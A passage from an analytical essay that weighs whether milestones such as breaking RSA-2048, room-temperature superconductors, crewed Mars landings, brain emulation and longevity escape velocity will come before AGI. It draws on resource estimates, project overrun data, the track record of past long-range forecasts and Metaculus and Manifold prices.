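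Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to factor a 2048-bit RSA integer have fallen. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated 20 million physical qubits. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, cut this to under a million without assuming better hardware. His method replaces arithmetic on one huge number with arithmetic on its remainders after division by thousands of small primes. Each remainder fits in a few qubits. The method then keeps only the leading digits of the result. It needs about 1,400 logical qubits, compared with more than 6,000 before, but takes longer.

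Two company teams have since proposed denser error-correcting codes, which pack many logical qubits into one block. Their papers are *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) and *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Time for one round of error checks |
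|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 1 microsecond |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | 1 microsecond |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | 1 microsecond |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | About 102,000 | 97 days | 1 millisecond |
| Cain and colleagues, smallest version | 11,000 to 14,000 | Years | 1 millisecond |

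A machine with the headline figure of 10,000 qubits would therefore have to run for years without a fatal error. The dense codes also require connections between distant qubits, which are hard to build. Both teams work for companies that hope to profit from such designs, but the downward trend doesn't depend on them alone. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, November 2026) cuts the number of resource-intensive logic operations in Gidney's circuit by another 15% with a similar number of logical qubits, and by 46% with about 1,800 logical qubits.

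Existing hardware is far smaller. Cain and colleagues say the best processors have at most a few hundred physical qubits. Other physicists have trapped 6,100 atoms that could serve as qubits, but they did not compute anything with them.

Quantum computers have improved faster in quality than in size. In October Quantinuum (2026) announced that a logical qubit on its 98-qubit Helios machine had stored information with about five errors per million rounds of checking, a hundredth of the best published rate on any other type of hardware. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports that going from 7 to 19 physical qubits per logical qubit cut errors about twelvefold, and going from 19 to 37 cut them about twelvefold again.

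If that pattern holds, another six or seven steps would bring errors down to about one in a trillion. At that error rate, each logical qubit would need about 300 physical ones, so 100 logical qubits would need about 30,000, which is also the company's projection. Gidney's circuit needs 1,400 logical qubits. With this code, they would require at least 420,000 physical qubits, over 4,000 times as many as Helios has. The parts of the machine that carry out the operations would need more.

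Storing information is also easier than computing with it. Errors were about ten times as common in a simple operation between two logical qubits as in storage. Counts of logical qubits can mislead. *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Infleqtion has 30 logical qubits in just 80 atoms, but its code can detect errors without being able to correct them. That isn't enough for a long calculation, which can't simply start again after every error.

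Quantinuum expects to have a fully error-corrected computer, Apollo, by 2029. No company or government has set an official date for breaking RSA-2048, so there is no schedule that could have slipped. The US standards agency NIST proposed in 2024 to phase out RSA-2048 after 2030 and disallow it after 2035, but those deadlines are for people protecting data, who have to plan for the worst case.

AI has already shortened some of the design work. Researchers at Harvard, Anthropic and the quantum company QuEra had language models design error-corrected circuits for eight tasks. Lupa.cz's *Anthropic navrhuje kvantové obvody, rekordní opravy kvantových chyb, korekce v reálném čase* reports that the combined demand for qubits and running time fell by a factor of between four and more than 9,100 compared with known designs. The largest reduction may partly reflect how little effort had gone into the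 older design. But a simulator can check each new circuit quickly, and AI has done best elsewhere in science when such quick checks were possible.

So an AI well short of AGI could keep reducing the size of the quantum computer needed to break RSA-2048, but people would still have to build it. If useful machines have about a hundred logical qubits in 2029, reaching well over a thousand will probably take several more years. In that case, RSA-2048 is more likely to be broken after the Metaculus date for AGI than before it, but quite likely to be broken before the expert panel's date of 2050.

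### Room-temperature superconductors

A superconductor carries current with no resistance and expels magnetic fields. Mercury-based ceramics discovered in 1993 do this at ordinary pressure, but only below about −140 °C. Lanthanum hydride does it at around −20 °C, but only under more than a million times atmospheric pressure. The milestone should count as reached only when several independent laboratories have made samples that show both properties at room temperature and ordinary pressure.

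On 22 July 2023 a South Korean team claimed to have such a material, LK-99, which it said superconducted at up to 127 °C. The ingredients were cheap and the recipe took only a few days in a furnace, so laboratories around the world tried it at once. Within about four weeks most specialists had concluded that the claim was wrong. Samples contained copper sulphide, whose resistance drops sharply at about 104 °C for reasons unrelated to superconductivity, and ordinary magnetism could explain why some pieces partly floated above a magnet. A group at a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart grew pure crystals of the material and found that they were insulators.

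A superconductor claim takes longer to check when the material is difficult to make or test. In October 2020 the physicist Ranga Dias and his colleagues reported a room-temperature superconductor that worked only when squeezed between diamonds. Few laboratories could attempt the experiment, and *Nature* didn't retract the paper until September 2022. Even two years is short compared with a trial of a drug against ageing. The obstacle to a room-temperature superconductor is feasibility, because nobody knows whether a suitable material exists.

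AI has produced many candidate materials but no room-temperature superconductor. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME program predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 looked stable enough to be worth making. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri looked through them and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. The same year, researchers in Berkeley reported that their robotic laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, but outside chemists who reanalysed the data concluded that none of them was new.

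Stability is also the easier property to predict. Physicists can calculate fairly well how a material like lanthanum hydride will superconduct, and they predicted lanthanum hydride's superconductivity before anyone had made the material. They have no theory as reliable for the ceramics that hold the temperature records at ordinary pressure, so a program searching for a better ceramic has little theory to guide it.

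A project date doesn't help predict the outcome of a search like this, because a single laboratory could make the discovery at any time. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a discovery is 1% a year. The chance of one would then be about 4% in the four years before the Metaculus date and about 21% in the 24 years before the panel's date.

General availability would take much longer than discovery. Researchers found the first ceramic superconductors in 1986, and in 2021 CFS tested its first large fusion magnet, made with later materials of the same kind.

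### People on Mars

Earth and Mars line up for a fuel-efficient flight about every 26 months. After the launch window at the end of 2026, the next ones open around the turn of 2028–29, in early 2031 and in the spring of 2033. The flight takes six to nine months. A crew that wants a fuel-efficient trip home then has to wait on Mars for well over a year, so the whole expedition lasts two and a half to three years. "People on Mars" could mean a landing or a safe return, which would come about two years later.

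Several steps had no demonstration as of early 2026:

- Refuelling in orbit. SpaceX's Starship would need a series of tanker flights before it left for Mars, and nobody had moved large amounts of very cold fuel between two spacecraft.
- Landing something heavy. NASA's one-tonne Perseverance rover is about the heaviest thing anyone has landed on Mars, and a crewed ship would weigh tens of tonnes.
- Leaving again. No rocket has ever taken off from Mars, and SpaceX wants to make the return fuel there. An instrument on Perseverance has made oxygen from the Martian air, 122 grams of it.
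- Keeping people alive for years with no deliveries. The longest single spaceflight so far lasted 437 days, in Earth orbit.

Target dates for sending people to Mars have repeatedly passed without a mission. In 1969 Wernher von Braun proposed a landing in 1982. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush set a goal of 2019. In 2017 Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, aimed to send people in 2024, and in 2024 he said 2028. In February 2026 he announced that SpaceX would concentrate on a city on the Moon and would begin building one on Mars in about five to seven years. NASA also puts the Moon first. It discusses sending astronauts to Mars in the 2030s at the earliest, and has no funded landing mission with a firm date.

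Even if everything went well, landing people on Mars before the Metaculus date would be barely possible. SpaceX would presumably want to land an empty Starship before risking a crew. If that succeeded in the 2028–29 window, people could leave in early 2031 and arrive late that year. A ship that missed the 2031 window by three months would have to wait until 2033.

AGI could design a better landing system or life-support plant for Mars, but it couldn't change the orbits that determine the launch windows. A much more powerful engine would widen those windows and shorten the flight, but it would have to be built and tested first. For now, the main limit is time, because each landing attempt has to wait for a launch window and then for the flight. A shortage of money is nearly as limiting.

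### What a schedule can tell a forecaster

A schedule is most useful as an estimate of the minimum time a project will take. If a project needs two launch windows to Mars, or ten more years of reactor assembly and testing, a forecaster can be fairly sure that it won't finish sooner. The published date is a much less reliable guide to when it will finish. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5% of the projects in a database of more than 16,000 large projects met both their budget and their deadline.

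The size of the overrun depends on the kind of project. On average, solar farms exceed their budgets by about 1% and nuclear power stations by 120%. Flyvbjerg attributes much of the difference to repetition, since builders of solar farms install the same small panel thousands of times and get better at it. Fusion plants seem much closer to nuclear stations in this respect, at least until a company has built around ten of them.

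A 2016 study of the Olympic Games that Flyvbjerg co-wrote gives average schedule delays of about 45% for dams and railways and 37% for computing projects. The Games have no delay because their opening date can't move, but their costs overrun by an average of 156%. A Mars mission also has a fixed launch window, but it can wait for the next one, so its delays come in multiples of 26 months.

Stretching the time left from December 2026 by 45% gives a rough correction.

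| Milestone | Published date | With a 45% overrun |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC reaches scientific breakeven | End of 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| Quantinuum's Apollo | End of 2029 | 2031 |
| First CFS plant on the grid | Early 2030s (taken as the end of 2032) | 2035 |
| ITER burns deuterium and tritium | 2039 | 2045 |

The correction moves only Apollo from one side of the Metaculus median to the other, and all four projects still come before the panel's date of 2050. The correction is probably too small for first-of-a-kind machines, because it draws on Flyvbjerg's data for dams and railways, which use proven technology. If SPARC starts in 2027, it will have taken six years instead of the four planned in 2021, an overrun of 50%. ITER was planned to reach first plasma in eight years and is now expected to take 24 to begin operating, an overrun of 200%.

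None of this works for a goal that depends on a discovery. Adding 45% to the time left requires an initial estimate, and a superconductor search has none. The roadmaps for a mouse connectome are more like SPARC's schedule, since the steps are known and people can count how many are done. A roadmap for curing ageing would mostly list experiments whose results determine the next step, so a missed date would be weak evidence about how much work was left.

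## The record of past long-range technology forecasts

Forecasters rely mostly on expert judgement to predict when goals without a schedule, such as curing ageing, will be reached. Forecasts whose dates have passed can test that judgement, but few people check them. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), an article by professional futurists, gives some of the reasons. Many forecasts belong to the client who paid for them, and futurists often offer a forecast as one possibility among several. Clients also act on a forecast soon after receiving it, so nobody gains much by scoring it decades later.

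### The RAND panels of 1964

In 1963 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, began asking experts to forecast the next fifty years. Gordon and Helmer (1964) describe the method, called Delphi, in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. The experts answer a questionnaire separately, which keeps the most outspoken from swaying the others. They then see a summary of the group's answers and the reasons for unusual ones, and answer again.

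Gordon and Helmer approached roughly 150 people, of whom 82 took part, in six panels. About half worked for RAND. The experts estimated how likely each development was to happen in various periods, and Gordon and Helmer used these estimates to work out the year by which each expert thought it had an even chance of happening.

| Development | Median year | Middle half of the experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
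| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | Not yet |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not yet |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not yet |
| Correcting some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | First clear success in 2000, in children with an inherited immune disease |

The space panel expected people to land on the Moon by about 1970, set up a permanent lunar base by 1984 and reach Mars by 2000. NASA had a budget and a timetable for the landing but not for the base or the Mars mission, so only the first forecast was right.

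Gordon (2016), in *The Delphi Method*, reviewed his own study and listed 13 forecasts that were on target and five big misses, including fusion and the Mars landing. He calls the review cursory, and it makes the predicted dates look more accurate than they were. The 13 include the oral contraceptive, which had been on sale in the United States since 1960, and automatic translation, which the panels expected before 1984 but which took several decades longer to become good enough for everyday use.

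*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), RAND's own informal review, adds that the experts expected the world population to reach 8 billion by 2100, a figure it had nearly reached by 2020. The review also notes that nobody has yet controlled ageing, but the experts expected this sometime between 2000 and 2100, so that forecast hasn't failed.

The panels also unintentionally forecast the order in which technologies would arrive. They expected that between 1984 and 2000 a machine would be able to understand a standard IQ test and score above 150, and they expected fusion power at about the same time. If today's language models count, the machine arrived decades late but still before fusion power. Someone who read the 1964 dates as a tie would have been wrong about both dates, but could still have guessed the order correctly by asking which technology needed less construction.

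Other early Delphi studies fared no better. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) describes a follow-up with the contributors to a 1969 forecast. Their predictions had proved too optimistic after only a few years, and many contributors had lost faith in the exercise.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant that it hadn't happened yet. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the forecasts met that standard.

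The rule is a little generous. If four judges gave a forecast a 1 and the other four gave it a 3, it would average 2 and pass, even though half the judges thought it hadn't happened. Many forecasts were also vague, such as the one predicting new techniques for keeping physically fit, and the judges disagreed most about the vague ones.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, tried to work out how confident Kahn and Wiener were in their main list of 100 innovations. Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each one, and that they would probably agree in 90% to 95% of cases. This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen, or only that they thought each of those had a good chance. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations,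 to which Kahn and Wiener gave even odds, "give or take a factor of five". That implies probabilities from 17% to 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were more than 83% likely. On the first reading, they expected about twice as many successes as they got.

A score of 45% is harder to interpret as a measure of skill because nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same hundred innovations for comparison.

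### Did computing forecasts do better?

Albright's scores are the main evidence for the claim, often made, that forecasts about computers have done better than forecasts about medicine or machines. He divided the hundred innovations into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, while no other field exceeded 50%. If the nine fields were equal in size, the other eight would have averaged about 40%.

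Some of that gap comes from what Kahn and Wiener chose to predict. One of their best-rated forecasts was "pervasive business use of computers", which was already well under way in 1967. Two of the four worst-rated were about human hibernation, which nobody had come close to achieving. A list that predicted the end of paper records and only modest improvements in surgery might have given the opposite result.

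However, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013) independently supports the claim. Fye and colleagues scored several hundred forecasts and also found that those about computers and robots were more accurate, though they couldn't explain why. Only the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecast looked had a statistically significant effect. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when. Predicted dates were about as likely to be too late as too early, so the record doesn't support adding a standard delay to every forecast.

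Albright's explanation is that computing had a long, steady trend. As chips became cheaper, more people could afford to experiment with them, and the uses they found funded the development of still cheaper chips. He advises forecasters to look for other technologies with falling costs and growing capabilities. Brain mapping has such a trend, although its cost per neuron has halved only about every five years. Atom-by-atom manufacturing and the treatment of ageing do not.

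Forecasters can also trust a trend too far. The inventor Ray Kurzweil based most of his forecasts on the growth of computing power, yet many of his worst misses are about computers. For example, he expected them to disappear into glasses and clothing by 2010. He was roughly right that chips would improve, but wrong about what people would do with them and how soon.

### Did past futurists do well or badly?

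The best-known disagreement about the record is between Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, and the software engineer Dan Luu. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky wanted forecasters who had thought seriously about technology but weren't famous for being right, so he chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He used only their non-fiction. Arb Research collected about a third of it, picked out the predictions and marked each one as correct, as incorrect, or as ambiguous or a near miss.

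Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored their predictions exactly as written. None of the futurists got more than about 10% right, and several were too vague to score. For comparison, he added some people he remembered as good predictors, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored about 50% on nine predictions, most of them five to ten years ahead.

| Forecaster | Scored for | Share correct | Share correct if ambiguous cases and near misses count as wrong |
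|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | Karnofsky | 44% of 52 | 35% of 66 |
| Clarke | Karnofsky | 47% of 277 | 40% of 325 |
| Heinlein | Karnofsky | 32% of 60 | 28% of 67 |
| Kurzweil | Luu | 7% of 59 | – |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | Luu | 3% | – |
| Patrick Dixon, futurist | Luu | 10% | – |

Luu objects that Karnofsky leaves near misses out of the total when they should count as misses. He is right, but the last column shows that this explains only a small part of the gap between their figures. Even with every doubtful case counted as wrong, Asimov and Clarke do several times better than Kurzweil.

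A bigger difference is what each scorer accepts as a correct prediction. Arb Research accepted some statements that Luu would have refused to score, such as a claim that something "may well" happen, which can't turn out false. Most of the writers' predictions also had no date, so Arb Research usually assigned them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. The high scores are therefore better evidence that Asimov and Clarke could predict what would happen than that they could predict when.

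The choice of forecasters matters at least as much. People get onto lists of famous futurists partly by making startling claims, which usually fail. Karnofsky's three writers had no need to sell their forecasts. In 1964, the RAND experts predicted that people would land on Mars by 2000, while Asimov predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed there by 2014. Asimov was right. But three writers are a small sample, and Heinlein got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right.

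Kurzweil's record shows how much the scoring rule alone can change a forecaster's measured accuracy. An admirer who co-founded a company with him claimed that 86% of his predictions had come true. Luu scored the list the admirer had cited and found that 7% had come true, or 11% counting a few arguable cases.

Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about a separate assessment, in which volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Karnofsky reports that 52% were flatly false, and that false or weakly false ones outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. He still calls Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu points out that these figures count individual ratings rather than predictions, and that the volunteers skipped questions as they pleased. When he averaged the ratings for each prediction, only three of the 105 came out as true.

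Luu's method is also flawed, because averaging pushes disputed predictions towards the middle of the scale. Only 32 of the 105 predictions (30%) come out as false, compared with 52% of the individual ratings. So 3% probably understates Kurzweil's success, though not by enough to make his record impressive.

Karnofsky argues that if science fiction writers guessing off the cuff got nearly half their predictions right, people who spend thousands of hours on AI forecasts and practise putting probabilities on their beliefs deserve at least as much trust. Luu replies that effort doesn't help if the key number is still a guess. In one of the reports Karnofsky relies on, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 ranges from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing becomes, and Luu says the estimate of that price drop came from someone who was not a specialist in computer hardware.

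Despite their different headlines, Luu and the more lenient evaluator both think that past forecasters were far too sure of themselves. Luu's strict scoring is the better guide for judging forecasts of whether a milestone will come before AGI, because those forecasts depend on dates, which the lenient scores mostly ignore. But his results come mainly from people who predicted radical change. They are a reason to distrust Kurzweil's date for longevity escape velocity, but a much weaker reason to distrust an engineer's date for a machine already under construction.

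### Genes, brains and ageing

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the human genome by 2005, and its leaders declared it complete in April 2003, two years early. The obstacle was throughput, which money and faster sequencing machines could increase. Laboratories could also split the genome among themselves, and they were racing a private company. But the 2003 version covered only about 92% of the genome. Scientists did not publish most of the rest until 2022, so a forecast that every letter would be read by 2005 would have been off by about 17 years.

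Six years after that announcement, the neuroscientist Henry Markram told an audience in Oxford that scientists could build a detailed simulation of a human brain within ten years. The European Union later backed his plan with one of its largest research grants. In 2015 his team published a simulation of about 31,000 rat neurons. The human brain has nearly three million times as many. The European project ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain.

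The genome scientists knew how to read a stretch of DNA and had to do it more cheaply, whereas Markram needed measurements of living neurons that nobody could make on that scale. A brain emulation is more like Markram's project, and a mouse connectome is more like the genome, provided that proofreading keeps getting cheaper.

Dates for ending ageing have slipped repeatedly. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016 he had moved the date from 2011 to 2029, a slip of 18 years in a 15-year period. According to Luu, Kurzweil had also started from an inflated figure, saying that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year annually when the real gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. His date has hardly moved since 2016, so it can soon be checked.

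Kurzweil's nanotechnology forecast was also far too early. In 1999 he expected nanotechnology to be in wide use by 2019, with computers built from carbon nanotubes instead of silicon transistors. As of 2026, the best published result in placing carbon atoms one step at a time is a pattern of 18.

These examples come from enthusiasts, and they don't prove that biomedical experts in general give dates that are too early. The RAND experts' date for general immunisation was much too early, but their date for gene therapy was almost exactly right.

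### Forecasts about AI

For several decades, the dates in AI forecasts also passed without the predicted advances. In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. The intelligent machine that the RAND experts forecast did not arrive by their predicted date either.

More recently, forecasters have often given dates that were too late. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, guessed that a computer would need about ten more years to beat a top professional in an even game. DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in 2016. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The median forecast was 2030 among experts and 2035 among superforecasters. Two companies' systems reached the gold-medal standard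 in July 2025.

The institute's newer panel seems to have made the same mistake. Before the survey closed, AI could already manage software tasks nearly as long as the panel's median forecast for the end of 2026. The institute has concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

All of these feats have answers that are quick to check, and AI has generally advanced fastest on such problems. Forecasts about AI in the physical world have more often been too early. For example, Kurzweil expected self-driving cars by 2010, but no car can yet drive itself in all conditions.

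### How errors in dates change the order

If every forecast is wrong by the same amount, the order doesn't change. What matters is the difference between the errors:

actual gap = forecast gap + milestone's delay − AGI's delay

Whether a milestone comes before AGI depends on the errors in both forecasts. E11 Bio's target for a mouse connectome is the end of 2029, about ten months before the Metaculus median for the "first general AI system". If both dates slip by five years, the connectome still comes first. If AGI arrives on the median date and the connectome is a year late, AGI comes first. If AGI arrives two years early, the connectome would have to be finished more than a year ahead of schedule to come first.

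If AGI arrives sooner than forecasters expect and biomedical milestones arrive later, the two errors add up, and a milestone forecast for five years before AGI could easily come after it. When the published dates are close, this is a good reason to doubt their order, especially if the milestone's date comes from an enthusiast.

AI forecasts have switched once from being too early to being too late, but they could switch back if the remaining obstacles to AGI are more like driving than Olympiad problems.

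Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Between July and October 2026, the median Metaculus date for a "general AI system" moved up by about two years. Anyone who now moves it up further because past forecasts were too late may be correcting an error that forecasters have already corrected. The panel had less opportunity to adjust its date of 2050, since it answered before GPT-6 Astra came out.

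Errors in forecasts of AGI and of other milestones may also become correlated. If AI speeds up biology, the same progress that brings AGI early could also bring some biomedical milestones early, mainly those delayed by analysis rather than by slow steps that can't be run in parallel. Past delays in medicine are therefore a better guide to how long a human trial of an ageing drug will take than to how long it will take to proofread a brain map.

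## What surveys and prediction markets say about the order

A forecaster who predicts the order directly doesn't have to compare two uncertain dates. Metaculus and Manifold both host questions about order. On Metaculus, each user enters a probability, and the site publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. On Manifold, users buy and sell shares with play money, and the price of a share serves as the probability.

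Mendonca, in *Will artificial superintelligence precede the achievement of longevity escape velocity*, asks Metaculus users which will come first, provided that at least one happens by 2300. The question uses the escape velocity test based on 70-year-olds who take a therapy. The AI has to outperform people at virtually everything, which is more than most definitions of AGI require. Since AGI can't arrive later than superintelligence, anyone who gives superintelligence a 92% chance of coming first should give AGI at least as high a chance. Under the question's wording, the answer would presumably also be yes if superintelligence arrived and escape velocity never did.

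Manifold's *Will we get AGI before we get fusion reactors?* requires a reactor to run for at least 24 hours at engineering breakeven or better for fusion to count. Related markets compare the timing of AGI with that of other milestones, including people on Mars and room-temperature superconductors.

Metaculus also has questions about the world five years after AGI, such as *Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension* (2024). A yes answer wouldn't show which came first, because the treatment could have arrived before or after AGI. For brain maps and molecular assemblers, the closest questions are only about dates. They include Manifold's *Full digitization (not necessarily emulation) of a human brain by 2035*, Metaculus' *Will a exascale volume of connectome be mapped* (2021), and a Manifold market on Drexler's assembler that the aggregator Accrue lists.

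| Question | Answer | Forecasters | Site and date of copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence before longevity escape velocity? | 92% | 142 | Metaculus, October 2025 |
| Mind uploading before AGI? | 0.5% | 92 | Metaculus, October 2026 |
| AGI before a human walks on the Moon again? | 33% | – | Manifold, April 2025 |
| AGI before fusion reactors? | 56% | 76 | Manifold, April 2025 |
| AGI before a human walks on Mars? | 69% | – | Manifold, April 2025 |
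| AGI before room-temperature superconductors? | 83% | – | Manifold, April 2025 |
| Radical life extension widely available five years after AGI? | 65% | 88 | Metaculus, November 2025 |
| Mind uploading by five years after AGI? | 4.5% | 85 | Metaculus, October 2026 |
| Exascale connectome public by June 2031? | 58% | 27 | Metaculus, October 2025 |
| Human brain digitised at synapse level by 2035? | 34% | 81 | Manifold, October 2025 |
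| General molecular assembler before 2035? | 32% | 14 | Accrue, June 2026 |

The four Manifold prices from April 2025 are in a sensible order, lowest for a funded Moon programme and highest for a superconductor search with no schedule. If traders misjudged when AGI will arrive, all four prices would be off in the same direction, so their ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages. The prices also predate GPT-6 Astra and Musk's decision to put the Moon ahead of Mars, both of which make AGI more likely to come before a Mars landing.

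### Do the separate dates imply the same order?

For fusion, separate forecasts of the two dates roughly agree with the market price for AGI coming first. The Metaculus forecast gives the "first general AI system" an equal chance of arriving in each of four periods, divided at March 2028, November 2030 and October 2036. Manifold traders gave fusion about an 11% chance of arriving by the middle of the first period, 20% by the middle of the second, 40% by some point in the third and at least 55% by the last. If the two dates are independent, the chance that AGI comes first is between 57% and 69%. The market price was slightly lower, at 56%, but traders set it before Metaculus forecasters moved their AGI date earlier.

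The fusion prices contain small errors. Traders gave a 71% chance of a reactor before 2040 but a 70% chance of one before 2041, which can't be less likely. They also still gave a 1% chance of one before 2025, though that date had passed. A difference of a few points between two Manifold prices therefore means very little.

The forecasts for mind uploading fit the table less well. In October 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that someone would fully emulate a human brain by January 2042, with a median date of November 2073. They also give a 25% chance that the first general AI system arrives after October 2036. If these dates were independent, emulation would come first perhaps 5% to 10% of the time, at least ten times the 0.5% in the table.

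The definition of AGI can't explain much of this gap. Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) counts an emulation as a form of human-level digital intelligence, so emulation could be the first route, but 434 forecasters gave this only a 1% chance. A better explanation is that the dates aren't independent. Forecasters probably expect an early emulation mainly in futures where AGI has already arrived and done most of the work of developing it.

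A small Manifold market, *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, stood at 38%. Interpolating between the Metaculus dates gives an overall probability of about 34% by 2053, whether or not AGI arrives. The two figures would mean that AGI makes uploading slightly less likely, which is hard to believe. But the Manifold figure comes from only seven traders, one of whom has published on brain emulation and commented that they had become much more pessimistic about it arriving before AGI.

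The forecast dates for longevity escape velocity are late enough to support the prediction that AGI will come first. The median forecast for superintelligence is about 28 months after "weakly general" AI, or around the start of 2030. The median for a country reaching escape velocity was May 2054, though the range is extremely wide. In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters put a quarter of their probability before June 2039 and 17% after 2499.

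Closely related questions can have contradictory answers. In October 2025, Metaculus's median date for lifespans growing by at least 0.75 years per year was June 2062. That was eight years later than the date for escape velocity, which requires a full year of growth per year and so should be harder to reach. The 0.75-year question may cover more than one country, and it had only half as many forecasters.

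Forecasts about the worm *C. elegans* have a similar problem. On Metaculus, 115 forecasters gave a 33% chance that someone would upload the worm before 2030 to the satisfaction of top computational neuroscientists. On another question, ten forecasters put a model that reproduces 90% of the worm's behaviour in 2063, with a 25% chance before 2044. Neuroscientists might accept an upload that fell short of 90%, but the two groups of forecasters probably also disagree about the science.

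The least consistent set of prices is in Manifold's *What will be true about AGI and longevity in 2040?*, from May 2026. It lists four outcomes of which only one can be true:

- AGI has not arrived (24%).
- AGI has arrived, but nobody has used it in longevity research (9%).
- Researchers have used AGI, but without significant advances (82%).
- AGI has arrived, and longevity research has made significant advances (18%).

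These percentages add up to 133%. A "significant advance" here means doubling life expectancy at birth to at least 160 years, so even 18% looks high.

### Brain maps and assemblers

An exascale connectome probably means about an exabyte of image data, roughly what a whole mouse brain would produce, so the 58% for June 2031 is the closest thing in the table to a forecast for the mouse connectome. It is consistent with the cost figures, but only 27 people had answered, and a Metaculus question specifically about mapping a mouse brain had five forecasters.

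The 34% for a human brain is much harder to reconcile with those costs. Under the market's rules, the map must include at least 90% of the synapses, along with their approximate strength, the type of each cell and the insulation on its axons. The market's creator argues in the comments that new optical methods could scan slices a centimetre thick and map the whole brain for less than $100 million. That is about $70 per cubic millimetre, nearly 3,000 times less than the most hopeful estimates for a first mouse brain.

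Another trader puts the chance below 5%. He argues that the job would need about 1,000 electron microscopes with 1,000 beams each, a custom building that nobody has funded, and several years of scanning. He thinks this would hold even if prototype AGI appeared in 2026, because people and robots would still have to build the equipment. The creator replies that Manifold allows insider trading and hints at knowing about unpublished technology. The creator may well know of some, and bringing out private knowledge is one of the main reasons to have a market. But until somebody publishes the method, the published costs support the sceptic's view.

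The assembler market also looks too high. Its 14 traders gave about a 30% chance by 2035, but the 2022 nanotechnology forecast is only about 15% by 2040, even after an update for earlier AGI.

### Why the life-extension forecast nearly doubled

The median forecast on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension* rose from 35% in January 2025 to 65% that November. No trial result from 2025 would justify such a large change.

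January was a low point. Metaculus' *Will an FDA-approved diagnostic test that predicts individual response to longevity interventions* (2025) shows, in its list of related questions, that the figure was 46% in autumn 2024 and 50% by February 2025. It reached 65% in June, dipped to 60% in September and then returned to 65%. The rise is 19 points when measured from autumn 2024, compared with 30 from January.

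The number of forecasters also grew from 49 to 88, so the median could have nearly doubled to 65% without anyone changing their mind. A median of 65% requires 44 of the 88 to answer 65% or more. If all 39 newcomers did so, only five of the original 49 would have to. Some of the original group were probably that optimistic already, since their mean was 41.5%, well above their median.

Some people may have raised their estimates as well, but probably not because of news from biology. Between February and June 2025, the life-extension figure rose from 50% to 65%, while a related forecast, that an approved treatment will reverse at least ten years of biological age before 2032, slipped from 22% to 20%. Metaculus' *By 1 January 2067, will any medical interventions for healthy adults extend* (2020) lists the later value. An earlier expected date for AGI doesn't explain the rise either, since it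 would leave medicine less time to advance beforehand and should lower the figure. Forecasters may instead have come to expect more from AGI once it exists.

The forecast for *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (Aldred, 2024) also rose, from 1% with 76 forecasters in November 2025 to 4.5% after nine more had joined. The forecast date for a country reaching escape velocity moved from September 2050 to May 2054 within weeks in autumn 2025, while the number of forecasters rose only from 140 to 142. Changes this large mean that a single reading can't be taken as the forecasters' settled view.

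The forecast of the order has been much steadier than the forecast dates. On an early version of the escape-velocity question, 74 forecasters put the chance of AGI coming first at 70%. The median was 89% in autumn 2024 and 92% a year later. The mean in autumn 2024 was only 80%, so a minority must give escape velocity a good chance of coming first.

### What the expert surveys asked

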